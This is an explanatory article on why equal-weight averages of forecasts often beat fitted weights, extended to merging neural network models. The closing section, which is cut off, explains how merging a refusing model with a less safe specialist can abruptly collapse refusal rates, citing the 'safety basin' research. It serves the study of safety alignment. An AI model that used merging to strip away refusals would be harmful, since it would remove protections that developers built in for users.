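In the example, equal coefficients miss the optimum by δ = 0.5 − 0.696 = −0.196. Since var(D) is 1.275, the penalty is 0.049, the difference between 0.931 and 0.882.

Fitted coefficients differ from the optimal ones by a random amount. With T past observations, a regression estimates c* with a variance of about σ²opt/(T var(D)). Multiplying this by var(D) gives the expected penalty, σ²opt/T, because var(D) cancels out. When two forecasts are nearly identical, their shares are hard to estimate from past data, but a given error in the shares does little harm.

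With N members there are N − 1 coefficients to fit, because the last one follows from the others. Each costs about σ²opt/T, so fitting pays if

(variance of the equal average) − σ²opt > σ²opt(N − 1)/T.

In the example, 0.882/T equals 0.049 when T is 18. With a shorter record than that, the equal average should do better, and with a longer one the fitted coefficients should. For two unbiased forecasts, the break-even point simplifies to

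T = 4v(1 − ρ²) / (v − 1)²,

where v is the worse forecast's error variance divided by the better one's.

| Variance ratio (v) | Break-even T, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 440 | 330 | 84 |
| 1.25 | 80 | 60 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 18 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The smallest figures are only rough, because the approximation assumes a fairly large T, but the range is wide. If one forecaster's error variance is twice the other's, a few observations are enough to justify unequal coefficients. If the variance is 10% larger and the correlation is 0.5, a forecaster would need more than 80 years of quarterly data. By the same calculation, justifying unequal coefficients for the airline forecasts of 1953 would have taken over a century of monthly data.

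Combining more forecasts increases the amount of data needed to estimate the coefficients well enough to beat an equal average. If the equal average's error variance is 5% above that of the optimal coefficients, estimated coefficients only match the equal average once there are 20(N − 1) observations, where N is the number of forecasts. Three forecasts require 40 observations, and ten require 180, which is 45 years of quarterly data.

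Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give another reason why fitting coefficients may not help. Part of the shared error comes from unforeseeable events. This part doesn't affect the optimal coefficients or the gain from using them, but it makes the coefficients harder to estimate. If an unforeseeable shock with variance 2 is added to both forecasts' errors in the example, the gain is still 0.049, but σ²opt rises from 0.882 to 2.882, so the break-even point rises from 18 observations to 59.

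### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better coefficients is small. Elliott (2011) argued in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that most researchers had studied estimation error and neglected the size of the possible gain.

Equal coefficients are exactly optimal whenever each member's error variance plus its covariances with all the others, which is its row sum in Σ, is the same for every member. The members need not be interchangeable. For example, four forecasters with equal error variances could form two pairs, with the same high correlation between errors within each pair and the same lower correlation across pairs, and an equal average would still be the best combination. When Σ is close to meeting the equal-sum condition, the gain from better coefficients is small.

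Elliott examined the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants predict GDP and other economic figures every quarter. Among 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one pair had negatively correlated errors, and most correlations were high. The two forecasters in a pair also usually had similar error variances. Both patterns would be expected if inaccurate forecasters tend to leave the survey and the rest read the same news.

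Elliott and Liao then compared equal and fitted coefficients for all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. The fitted coefficients always did better on the data used to fit them, as they must, but on other data the equal average did better in about half of the groups. In an earlier comparison, Elliott included groups with as few as 15 shared quarters, and the equal average did better in more than half of the 9,015 groups.

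They also simulated forecasters with equal error variances and no negative correlations. The table below shows results for seven forecasters, with coefficients fitted to 100 observations. The last column shows a method that compares the averages of different subsets and keeps the subset with the lowest past error.

| Mean squared error | Optimal coefficients, if known | Fitted | Equal | Average of chosen subset |
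|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random correlations, no negative optimal coefficients | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
| Random correlations, negative optimal coefficients possible | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |
| Six independent forecasters, one redundant | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.183 | 1.232 |
| Two independent forecasters, five redundant | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 |

In the first row, the best possible coefficients improve on the equal average by less than 2%, but estimating them adds several times as much error as they could remove. With 200 observations, about 90% of the gains in simulations of this kind would still be smaller than the expected error added by estimation.

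The last row is close to the worst case for an equal average. Five forecasters give almost the same forecast, so the average counts nearly the same information five times. The optimal combination averages the two independent forecasters and ignores the others. Choosing a subset does much better here than fitting all the coefficients, because it only requires identifying which forecasters to leave out.

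The second row is a problem for the argument. The survey supports similar variances and positive correlations, but those alone don't make the gain small. The result also depends on assuming that no optimal coefficient is negative, and without that assumption the fitted coefficients outperform the plain average. In 2011 Elliott justified the assumption partly by the success of plain averages, so the assumption is a weak basis for explaining that success. Negative coefficients arise easily when correlations are high, as the example with standard deviations of 10 and 12 shows.

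### Making do with less information

As a compromise between equal coefficients and the full formula, Smith and Wallis advised forecasters who fit coefficients to ignore the covariances and make each coefficient proportional to one divided by the member's mean squared error. In the running example, this gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 and an error variance of 0.894, which achieves three-quarters of the gain that the optimal coefficients offer over equal ones. For normally distributed errors, estimation noise in these coefficients also adds only about a quarter as much to the error variance as noise in the estimated optimal coefficients.

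| Expected error variance | 10 observations | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coefficients | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Fitted, ignoring covariances | 0.918 | 0.906 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| Fitted with the full formula | 0.970 | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.891 |

The full formula outperforms the simpler one only after about 55 observations. This figure is a large-sample approximation that assumes nothing changes over time. It suggests that the puzzle has more to do with fitting covariances than with using past accuracy.

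Constraining the coefficients is another way to reduce the noise. In *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) compare common constraints, including requiring the coefficients to sum to one, ruling out negative ones, and doing both. A tighter constraint on regression coefficients can never improve the fit to past data and may pull them away from their true optimum, but it can make them less erratic. Zou and colleagues explain that ruling out negative coefficients has the same effect as lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances before applying the formula. For the forecasters with standard deviations of 10 and 12, this constraint gives all of the weight to the better one, whose error variance is 100. That sacrifices almost no accuracy, since estimating the unconstrained coefficients from 40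 observations would raise their expected error variance from 97.7 to 100.2.

Equal coefficients are the tightest constraint, because they leave nothing to fit. A forecaster can also shrink the fitted coefficients towards them. At the break-even point in the running example, a typical fitted coefficient is as far from the optimum as the equal one, about 0.196, and the two errors are independent. Going halfway between them therefore halves the penalty and gives an expected error variance of 0.907, compared with 0.931 for either alone. But the best amount of shrinkage depends on the unknown optimum. In simulations by Elliott and Liao, the error of a standard shrinkage method was mostly within a few thousandths of the equal average's.

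Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink towards coefficients based on past performance, while also reducing the share of anyone whose current forecast is far from the others. In its simplest version, their method chooses non-negative coefficients that sum to one and minimise

sum of cᵢ²(yᵢ − m)² + λ × sum of (cᵢ − sᵢ)²,

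where m is the centre of the current forecasts, sᵢ is the share that member i's record suggests, and λ determines how much the record counts. They prove that, as the number of experts grows, the method's error shrinks at the same rate as that of a simple average. This means that the extra flexibility does no lasting harm, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. The evidence for improvement is empirical: the method outperformed the alternatives they tested on Walmart sales and on the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

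The first part of that formula resembles medians and trimmed means, which use no record of past accuracy. A winsorized mean is similar to a trimmed mean, but replaces the highest and lowest forecasts with the nearest remaining values instead of dropping them. Suppose five economists forecast growth of 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5 and 6.0%. The mean is 3.0%, higher than four of the five forecasts, but the median is 2.3% and both the trimmed and winsorized means are about 2.3%. All three can be calculated without knowing who made the extreme forecast.

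Studies disagree on whether the median is better than the mean. Wang and colleagues cite one that found no significant difference, Stock and Watson's, which favoured the mean, and others, including Galton's, that favoured the median. Trimmed and winsorized means have a clearer advantage when forecasts vary widely. But they can discard the forecast of the one person who knows something the others don't, which is why Su and colleagues combine the current forecasts with past performance.

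### Coefficients that move

The standard theory derives the optimal coefficients as if they were fixed numbers and only afterwards replaces them with estimates. Claeskens and colleagues object that estimates are random, and that this affects more than the variance. If c is the first forecast's estimated coefficient, two unbiased forecasts of a quantity μ give a combination whose expected value is

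μ + cov(c, y₁ − y₂).

For example, suppose y₁ is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below μ, and y₂ always misses by the same amount in the other direction. If c is 0.6 when y₁ is the higher forecast and 0.4 when it is the lower, the combination is always 0.2 too high. The coefficients can depend on the forecasts in this way because forecasters usually estimate them from the same data that produced the forecasts. If the coefficients are independent of the forecasts, the bias disappears and only the extra variance remains, as in the break-even calculation. Even then, the "optimal" combination is not guaranteed to beat the equal average, or even its own members.

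The optimal coefficients may also change over time, whereas everything so far assumes that Σ stays the same. Suppose that the two forecasters in the running example swap error variances after a change in the economy. The optimal coefficient for the first forecaster falls from 0.696 to 0.304. Keeping the old coefficient now gives an error variance of 1.078, which is worse than the 1.0 of the new better forecaster alone. An equal average still gives 0.931. Its coefficient is off by 0.196 in both periods, while the old one is now off by twice as much, and the added error variance grows with the square of that distance.

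Hendry and Clements, who attribute the success of averaging to flawed models and sudden shifts, showed that fitted coefficients may do worse than a plain average in such conditions. Allan Timmermann's 2006 review also linked the success of averaging to unstable models. A forecaster can respond by using only recent data, but this reduces T and makes the coefficients noisier. If relations between forecasters change every five years, a quarterly record never contains much more than 20 useful observations, however long it is.

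### Differences too small to detect

Forecasters also need far more data to tell whether fitted coefficients did better than to fit them. Suppose someone knows the optimal coefficients in the running example and wants only to show that they beat equal ones. If errors are normal and independent over time, the difference between the two squared errors has a mean of 0.049 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then need about 200 observations to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. With between 18 and 200 observations, fitting is worthwhile on average, but a test would probably fail to detect the improvement.

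Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, show that the usual tests also reject equal coefficients too rarely, because the test statistic doesn't follow the normal distribution that researchers use to judge it. In their simulations, a series depended on its previous two values, and they combined two models that each used one of those values. They used half of each sample for fitting and the other half for testing. When the optimal coefficient for the first model was 0.25, the test rejected equal coefficients less than half of the time for every sample size below 1,000. When equal coefficients were optimal, a 5% test should have rejected them 5% of the time, but it almost never did.

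Weak tests can explain why so many studies report no significant difference, but not why an equal average would do better than fitted coefficients across many comparisons, as it did in Elliott's. Error in estimating the coefficients is still the better explanation for that result.

Frazier and colleagues attribute the puzzle to the usual practice of fitting each model separately and then fitting the coefficients. Fitting everything in one step, to minimise the error of the final combination, lets the models complement each other from the beginning. In an example with daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, the puzzle appeared with the two-step method and disappeared with the one-step method. The one-step method requires access to the models' internal parameters, so it cannot be used to combine survey participants' answers or forecasts that other organisations have already produced.

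Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, tried something similar with neural networks. They simulated series that were mixtures of two standard kinds of process, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, with both parts subject to the same random shocks. One network learned to forecast the mixtures directly, which avoided fitting two models and then combining them. On real data, it beat an equal average of two networks, each trained on one kind of process, in only about 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the data set. A win rate doesn't show how large the wins were, but the result suggests that equal coefficients are hard to beat even with a much better way of learning the alternative. Montero-Manso's learned coefficients did very well in the M4 competition, but there the program combined nine methods, several of them much too simple for some of the series, so unequal coefficients had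 more room to improve on equal ones.

### Correcting the combination instead

Forecasters may gain more by using the combination's past errors than by adjusting its coefficients. In the airline example, the errors of the equal average were positive in March and April and negative in every other month. The correlation between one month's error and the next was about 0.54. Liu and Vasnev therefore added half of the previous month's error to each new forecast. This reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had achieved. The best possible coefficients would have reduced it by 0.1.

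Liu and Vasnev repeated this with the average forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. With the pandemic years excluded, adding half of the previous quarter's error reduced the root-mean-square error of one-quarter-ahead forecasts by about 15% for real GDP and industrial production and 14% for unemployment, but not for inflation. However, survey participants forecast the next quarter before the current quarter's figures are published, so they don't yet know the error that the correction uses. When Liu and Vasnev used only errors that forecasters would have known at the time, the gain was 1% for unemployment and zero for the other three variables. When they used an estimate of the current quarter in place of the published figure, the gain for unemployment rose to 5%.

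The correction is also relevant to the puzzle, because a regression is less efficient when its errors are correlated over time. Allowing for the correlation should therefore improve the coefficients as well as the forecasts. Liu and Vasnev report that the correction made optimal-coefficient combinations competitive where they had previously performed poorly.

### When equal coefficients should win

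An equal average should beat fitted coefficients when the relative gain from the best coefficients is less than (N − 1)/T. Forecasters rarely know that gain, but they often know what determines it. It is small when the members are about equally accurate and none largely duplicates another. If the outcome is hard for every member to predict, the gain is even smaller relative to the error added by estimating the coefficients. When relations change every few years, less of the record is useful for estimation. Economic surveys meet most of these conditions, which may be why so much of the evidence for equal coefficients comes from them.

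Someone has usually screened the forecasts before they are averaged, too. Stock and Watson chose their models with statistical criteria, and a professional forecaster presumably tries several approaches before submitting a number. Qian and colleagues argue that this screening makes the plain average look more robust than it is. In their example, one forecast comes from the correct model and the other always predicts the historical average. If the part of the outcome that the correct model can predict varies as much as the part it can't, weighting the two forecasts equally gives a mean squared error 25% higher than using the correct model alone, however long the record is. It is best here to find the better forecast and use only that.

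Finding the best member also takes much less data than finding the best combination. Up to constant factors, the unavoidable excess error is log(N)/T for the first and N log(1 + T/N)/T for the second when T is large. With N = 10 forecasts and T = 200 observations, these are about 0.012 and 0.15. A forecaster who suspects that one member is far better than the rest can therefore test that suspicion with a record too short for fitting all the coefficients.

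Most of the M4 series were too short to support nine coefficients each, but the runner-up got around this by fitting one rule for all the series from their combined data. That works only if a method that suits one series tends to suit others like it.

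## Whether fitted coefficients beat equal ones in model merging

Forecasters find equal coefficients hard to beat because their records are short. Developers who merge models often have far more data, since they can fit the coefficients on every labelled example they kept out of training. By the break-even rule, fitting coefficients for N sources on T observations beats equal averaging when the equal average's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by more than a fraction (N − 1)/T. That threshold is 9/40, or 22.5%, for ten economists with ten years of quarterly forecasts, but 9/10,000, or 0.09%, for ten models with 10,000 validation examples.

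The rule assumes averaged predictions and squared error, so it is only a rough guide to averaged parameters, and nobody seems to have applied it to them. But the difference is so large that if fitted coefficients still don't beat equal ones, ordinary estimation error is unlikely to be the reason. Instead, the validation data might differ from the data the model is later used on. A method might fit a separate coefficient for every layer, which multiplies the number of coefficients. Or developers might try so many merges on the same examples that the best score is partly luck.

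### Seventy-two versions of CLIP

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings. The learning rate varied up to a hundredfold, and training lasted four to sixteen passes through the data. They held out 2% of the training images, about 25,600, to select models and fit coefficients.

The greedy soup kept five of the models, so each of those had a coefficient of 1/5 and the other 67 had zero. The learned soup allowed any positive coefficients that sum to one. The researchers found them by gradient descent, minimising

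sum over held-out images of loss(β · f(x, α₁θ₁ + … + α₇₂θ₇₂), y),

where y is the correct label, α₁ to α₇₂ are the coefficients, and β adjusts how confident the merged model is. Another version learned a separate set of coefficients for each layer. For the prediction averages, they averaged the models' raw scores instead of their parameters.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted test sets (%) |
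|---|---|---|
| Prediction average, greedy selection | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Learned soup, by layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Prediction average of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Greedy soup, models tried in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Best individual model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Second-best individual model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

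Fitting clearly helped on ImageNet. The test set has 50,000 images, and if exactly one of two models is right on a tenth of them, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is about 0.14 points. The layer-wise soup's 1.4-point lead over the uniform soup is ten times that, but the gap between the greedy and learned soups is no larger than one standard error.

Estimation error was not an obstacle to fitting coefficients here. Under the break-even rule, fitting one coefficient per model adds estimation error equal to 71/25,600, or 0.3%, of the loss. Fitting separate coefficients for each of the network's 12 main blocks would raise this to 3.3%, but the soup with layer-wise coefficients was still the most accurate.

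Most of the improvement came from leaving models out. The greedy soup can only include or exclude a model, but it achieved three-quarters of the layer-wise soup's lead over the uniform soup. Some of the 72 models had been trained at high learning rates, which made them less accurate and put error barriers between them and the others. In a separate test with 12 versions of ALIGN, another image model, all the versions were accurate, and the uniform and greedy soups both beat the best individual model, the greedy soup by 0.5 points.

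### Equal coefficients under shift

The order was reversed on the shifted test sets, where the uniform soup was the most accurate, 0.4 to 0.7 points ahead of the fitted ones. Averaging predictions gave a similar result. Greedy selection raised the prediction average's accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 1.3 points on the shifted sets. Barriers between models cannot explain that drop, because a prediction average has none. A more likely explanation is that coefficients fitted to ordinary ImageNet photographs were not the best ones for sketches and paintings.

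Forecasters have the same problem when the economy changes, because a coefficient fitted to the old conditions can be further from the new optimum than an equal coefficient. More validation data from the old conditions would only make a model developer more certain of the old coefficient.

But equal coefficients lead by only a small margin, and the result comes from one set of fine-tuned models. Sampling error from the test images is probably between 0.1 and 0.2 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the lead. A different set of 72 models could still have ranked the methods differently. When Wortsman and colleagues added the models one at a time, in three random orders, they found the greedy and uniform soups comparable under distribution shift. The results are stronger evidence that equal coefficients are a safe choice for unfamiliar data than that they are the best choice.

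Averaging at all mattered much more than the choice of soup. Every soup beat the best individual model under distribution shift by about three points or more, while the soups were within 0.7 points of one another. Choosing a single model was riskier, because the two best models on ImageNet were half a point apart there but four points apart on the shifted sets.

### Better than the best model in hindsight

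A larger test used 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G, one of the most accurate image models of its time. The greedy soup included 14 of them.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model picked on held-out data | 90.72 | 84.38 |
| Best model in hindsight | 90.78 | 84.68 |
| Prediction average, greedy selection | 90.93 | 84.33 |
| Greedy soup | 90.94 | 85.02 |

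The hindsight row gives individual models an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose the best one for each column after seeing the results. The greedy soup still beat the chosen model in both columns, although on two of the individual test sets at least one model did significantly better than the soup. The results were closer in a similar test with 20 versions of BASIC, another large image model. The soup beat the best model in hindsight by 0.1 points on ImageNet but trailed it on the mean of the shifted sets, at 86.4% against 86.5%.

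These are strong results for averaging. They show that a selected average can beat the best member, but because the comparison doesn't include a uniform soup, they don't show how much of the benefit came from the selection.

### Where equal coefficients fail outright

Equal coefficients did much worse on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned each of five language models 32 times on each of four classification tasks, with learning rates that varied up to a thousandfold. The uniform soup did not beat the best individual model in any of the 20 combinations of model and task, and sometimes it scored far below it. On paraphrase recognition, the best fine-tuned BERT-large scored 88.8 and the uniform soup 15.8. The greedy soup beat the best individual model in ten combinations and tied with it in the other ten.

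An averaged forecast's squared error is never higher than the average of its members' squared errors, but this guarantee does not cover averaged parameters. The large gain from fitting coefficients comes mainly from excluding bad or incompatible models, so it is little evidence of how to weight the good ones.

The text experiments also had much less data. One task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, has only 277 validation examples. With 32 models, the break-even threshold is 31/277, or 11%, which is closer to the economists' situation than to ImageNet's. Each example changes the score by 0.36 points, so when the greedy soup raised one model's score from 78.3 to 79.1, it got about two more answers right. The published scores are for the validation sets, so if the researchers also used those examples to build the greedy soups, the soups could not have scored below the best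 individual model.

Equal coefficients can also fail when every model is good. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) averaged language models of different sizes. They first expanded the smaller model to the larger one's size, setting the added parameters so that its behaviour hardly changed. Performance often collapsed when the weights were nearly equal. The mixtures that worked gave one model 96% or 98% of the weight. For the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the best mixture averaged 75.3% over 16 benchmarks, compared with 70.4% and 74.2% for the original models.

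A mixture that is 98% one model stays close to that model in parameter space, so it probably avoids the loss barrier between the two models. Forecasters have no such reason to prefer very unequal coefficients. They give a forecast a tiny share because it is inaccurate or adds little to the others.

### Public checkpoints of language models

Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging helps with public fine-tuned language models, most of which were not trained with merging in mind. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and 12 fine-tuned checkpoints of each. They merged random subsets of these checkpoints with six methods and measured mean accuracy on 16 benchmarks. Only the simplest method, task arithmetic, reliably gave more than negligible gains over the base model.

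The winning method in the paper, task arithmetic, was an equal average of the models. Task arithmetic usually means adding task vectors to the base, and the paper's main formula does this with every coefficient set to 1. But according to an appendix, the experiments used a software setting that divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. The merged model was therefore the base plus the mean task vector, which is the uniform soup. With the setting turned off, so that the task vectors were summed instead of averaged, accuracy fell quickly as the scaling factor increased.

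| Checkpoints merged | Merges that beat the base model | Mean change from the base model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

The gains over the base models are small, but the typical checkpoint was more than a point worse than its base, so an average of 12 checkpoints beat its typical member by about two points. Hitit and colleagues also report that these averages beat the best checkpoint for three of the four base models. That claim is hard to accept because nine of the 12 Qwen3 4B checkpoints in the same table score better than the supposed best one.

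The other five methods, which include TIES and Model Stock, change the update without fitting a coefficient for each checkpoint. The study is therefore good evidence against elaborate ways of merging unrelated checkpoints, but only indirect evidence against fitted coefficients.

There may be little to gain from fitting the coefficients in this case. The task vectors were almost at right angles to one another, and an average of 12 such vectors of equal length is only about 29% as long as each of them, so the merged model stays near the base. Multiplying the averaged update by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly changed accuracy, although multiplying it by 10 did serious damage. Since accuracy was so insensitive to the size of the whole update within that range, modest changes to the individual shares probably matter little either.

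### Searching, and getting lucky

Trying every combination of coefficients soon becomes impractical as the number of models grows, according to the survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024). With coefficients in steps of 0.1, ten models have 92,378 possible mixtures, and 16 models have more than three million. Some researchers therefore use evolutionary or Bayesian methods, which choose the next mixtures to try based on the scores of earlier ones.

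*If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (Khalifa, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used an evolutionary search to merge 16 checkpoints of 104 billion parameters each, taken from the development of a large language model. The search looked for the mixture with the highest mean score on a pair of tasks, such as programming and following instructions, where checkpoints that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. It started from equal coefficients and tested one mixture at each of 50 steps. The best mixtures beat the uniform soup and the other merging baseline by up to 2.2 points, and they gave some weight to almost all 16 checkpoints, including ones that were poor at both tasks.

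The search and the comparison used the same benchmarks, so luck may account for part of the gain. Suppose 50 mixtures are equally good and each is scored on two tests of 500 questions. Suppose also that, for any two mixtures, one is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the questions. If their chance errors are otherwise independent, the luckiest will score about 1.6 points above the average. A search that settles on similar mixtures should benefit less from luck, but the example shows that a two-point gain may overstate the real improvement. Khalifa and colleagues also tested their merges on two benchmarks that the search had not used, and report that performance there did not suffer. This suggests that the search did not harm other abilities, but it doesn't show how much of the 2.2 points would remain on new questions from the original tasks.

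Calculating the coefficients from measurements the developer already has takes less computation. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (Yu and Choi, 2025) merged checkpoints from within individual fine-tuning runs of Gemma 2B, a small language model. It set each checkpoint's coefficient in inverse proportion to its training loss, with an extra penalty for lower-ranked checkpoints. This leaves one main setting to tune, however many checkpoints there are.

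Yu and Choi's abstract describes a gain of up to 5% over equal coefficients, but in their results the 5% is a relative improvement over the last checkpoint in the merge, from 21.7% to 22.8% on a combined mathematics score. The run's final checkpoint, which they left out of the merge, scored 22.4%. When they rescored the last checkpoint in the merge on different hardware, its score rose from 21.7% to 22.3%, a larger difference than the merge's 0.4-point lead over the final checkpoint. They also chose this merge from several by its score on the same benchmarks. In their alignment experiment, the best loss-weighted merge scored 49.2% and its equal-weight counterpart 48.9%.

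There is little sign that unequal coefficients help much within a single run. In ByteDance's pretraining experiments, the choice of coefficients mattered while the model was changing quickly but made a negligible difference later.

### Models that differ only by chance

Fitting coefficients should not help when models differ only in their random seed. Before training, a developer has no reason to expect one seed to do better than another, or to make errors that overlap more with the rest. The sum of a model's expected error variance and its covariances with the other models is therefore the same for every model, which is Elliott's condition for equal coefficients to be optimal, though the gain from averaging can still be small.

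*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) averaged four such versions of Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. On 743 questions, the averaged model was 0.3 points more accurate than the mean of the four versions, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.3. A test of that size could easily miss a gain of half a point, so the result does not show that averaging was useless.

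*Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's technical report on its language model of the same name, describes mixed results from averaging models trained with different random seeds. An equal average of several such models slightly improved the multilingual version after ordinary fine-tuning but did not help after training on human preferences. For the programming version, Cohere averaged only the best two or three models and found that this consistently gave a better starting point for further training.

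### Coefficients as priorities

Coefficients take on another role when the members have different skills. Take two specialists, A and B, each perfect at its own task, and suppose that the loss on a task grows with the squared distance from its specialist. If A has coefficient c and the distance between them is 1, the merged model's loss is (1 − c)² on A's task and c² on B's. A developer who gives A's task importance w and B's task importance 1 − w wants to minimise

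w(1 − c)² + (1 − w)c².

The minimum is at c = w, so the best coefficient equals the task's importance. Equal coefficients are right if the tasks matter equally. The developer cannot determine that from validation data, but can use the data to measure how sensitive each task is. If the loss on A's task rises four times as steeply as the loss on the other task, the best coefficient for equally important tasks is 0.8 instead of 0.5. In practice, the benchmarks in the developer's score determine the priorities, so an ability that the score leaves out, such as refusing harmful requests, does not affect the coefficients.

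Cohere chose its merging coefficients largely by hand. Separate teams started from the same instruction-following model and trained specialists in areas such as programming, safety and mathematics. Cohere then merged the specialists using coefficients that sum to one. If a merged model was weak in some area, the developers raised that specialist's coefficient. They also tried small changes to the best mixture so far. Raising a specialist's coefficient usually improved the merged model in that area, but the effect on other areas was much harder to predict.

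Cohere found that more complex merging methods brought no significant improvement. This fits work by Prateek Yadav and colleagues, which, according to Khalifa and colleagues, suggests that different methods perform about equally well on very large models. But this finding is about merging methods, and Cohere's developers still thought the coefficients worth searching for. That makes sense if the search was partly a way to decide what the model should be good at.

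Most of the work in the search was evaluation, because Cohere used about 500 measures to guide the final model. With so many measures, a lucky score on any one of them matters less than it would in a search over two benchmarks. Cohere also left one specialist at a time out of the merge to test whether that specialist was harming the others. Small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' training data could cause such harm. Cohere concluded that keeping the specialists consistent was more important than making each as good as possible.

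Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the original CLIP model with versions fine-tuned on six image collections, including food, cars and textures, and tested the result on CIFAR-100, which none of the models had been trained on. Accuracy was 6.4 points higher than the original model's, but it depended substantially on which fine-tuned versions were included.

Averaging specialist models equally tends to dilute what each has learned. Khan and colleagues measured this with four specialised versions of Laya, including ones trained to resist misleading instructions hidden in a text or to handle long inputs. They calculated how much of each specialist's advantage over a plain fine-tuned model remained after merging.

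| Method | Share of the specialists' gains kept (95% interval) | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 52% (38 to 64) | +1.7 |
| Task vectors added in full | 42% (3 to 63) | −9.0 |
| TIES | 64% (50 to 76) | +1.5 |
| One model trained on all the data, two versions | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 |

Here a task vector is the difference between a specialist and the plain fine-tuned model. Adding four task vectors at full strength to the plain model gives that model a coefficient of minus three, and doing so caused much more harm than averaging. TIES kept more of the gains than the equal average, but the intervals overlap. Replacing one specialist with a version trained from another seed could also shift the equal average's result by up to 8 percentage points.

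Combining the models' predictions instead of their parameters kept between 26% and 54% of the gains. The only way of combining predictions that matched the equal parameter average was to take the most confident model's answer instead of averaging. Averaging therefore dilutes the gains in predictions as well as in parameters. If only one of four models can handle a question, the other three pull the average towards their answer. The same problem arises in forecasting when one forecaster has information that the others lack.

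No merge performed nearly as well as a single model trained on all the data. Retraining Laya takes about five minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so its developers can easily do that instead of merging. Cohere had a stronger reason to merge, because its teams could develop their specialists separately and then adjust the balance between them without retraining the whole model.

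## What happens to safety when a safe model is merged with a less safe one

Developers often want to merge a general model that refuses harmful requests with a specialist that refuses fewer of them, hoping to keep the specialist's skill and the general model's refusals. Averaging often improves accuracy, but it may affect safety differently, because refusing is closer to a yes-or-no decision than to a quantity.

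### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a model gives each request an internal refusal score and refuses when the score is above zero. If a safe model's score is 3 and a less safe model's is −1, the average is 1, which is a refusal. If the scores are 1 and −3, the average is −1, and the request gets an answer. The safe model refuses and the less safe one complies in both cases, so the result of averaging depends on the size of each score as well as its sign.

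As we move gradually from the safe model's parameters to the unsafe model's, in the simplest case the merged model switches once from refusing each harmful request to complying with it. A safety test measures how many requests the model still refuses. If many of the switches happen at about the same point, the safety score will stay flat for a while and then drop sharply.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found a drop like this in four open language models. They moved each model's parameters in random directions and tested it on 80 harmful requests. Near the original parameters, in a region they call the safety basin, the refusal rate hardly changed. Further away, it collapsed abruptly, although the models still wrote fluent text. Scores on mathematics, history and policy questions declined gradually. *AsFT* (2025) defines the safety basin as the region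 where the rate of harmful answers stays below a chosen threshold.

A merge moves the parameters in one direction, though, and safety may break down sooner in that direction than in a random one. A developer therefore can't use the width of the basin to determine how much of an unsafe specialist a merge can safely include.

The squared-error guarantee doesn't apply to safety either, because the number of harmful answers, like accuracy, isn't convex. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) shows that averaging the predictions of more models of a similar kind never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex. With classification error, adding models eventually improves the average's performance on cases that a very large ensemble would get right and worsens it on the others.

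Averaging models would make refusals more or less frequent depending on the models' mean score for a request. If a model refuses when its score is above 0, and scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a single model refuses 69% of the time and an average of nine independent models refuses 93% of the time. If the mean is −1, averaging lowers the refusal rate from 31% to 7%.

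### The first study

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) measured the safety of merged language models in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, to their knowledge the first study to do so. They merged the general model Mistral with MAmmoTH, which specializes in science and mathematics, and merged Llama 3 with OpenBioLLM, which specializes in biology. To score safety, they gave each model 1,733 harmful prompts and calculated the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier judged safe.

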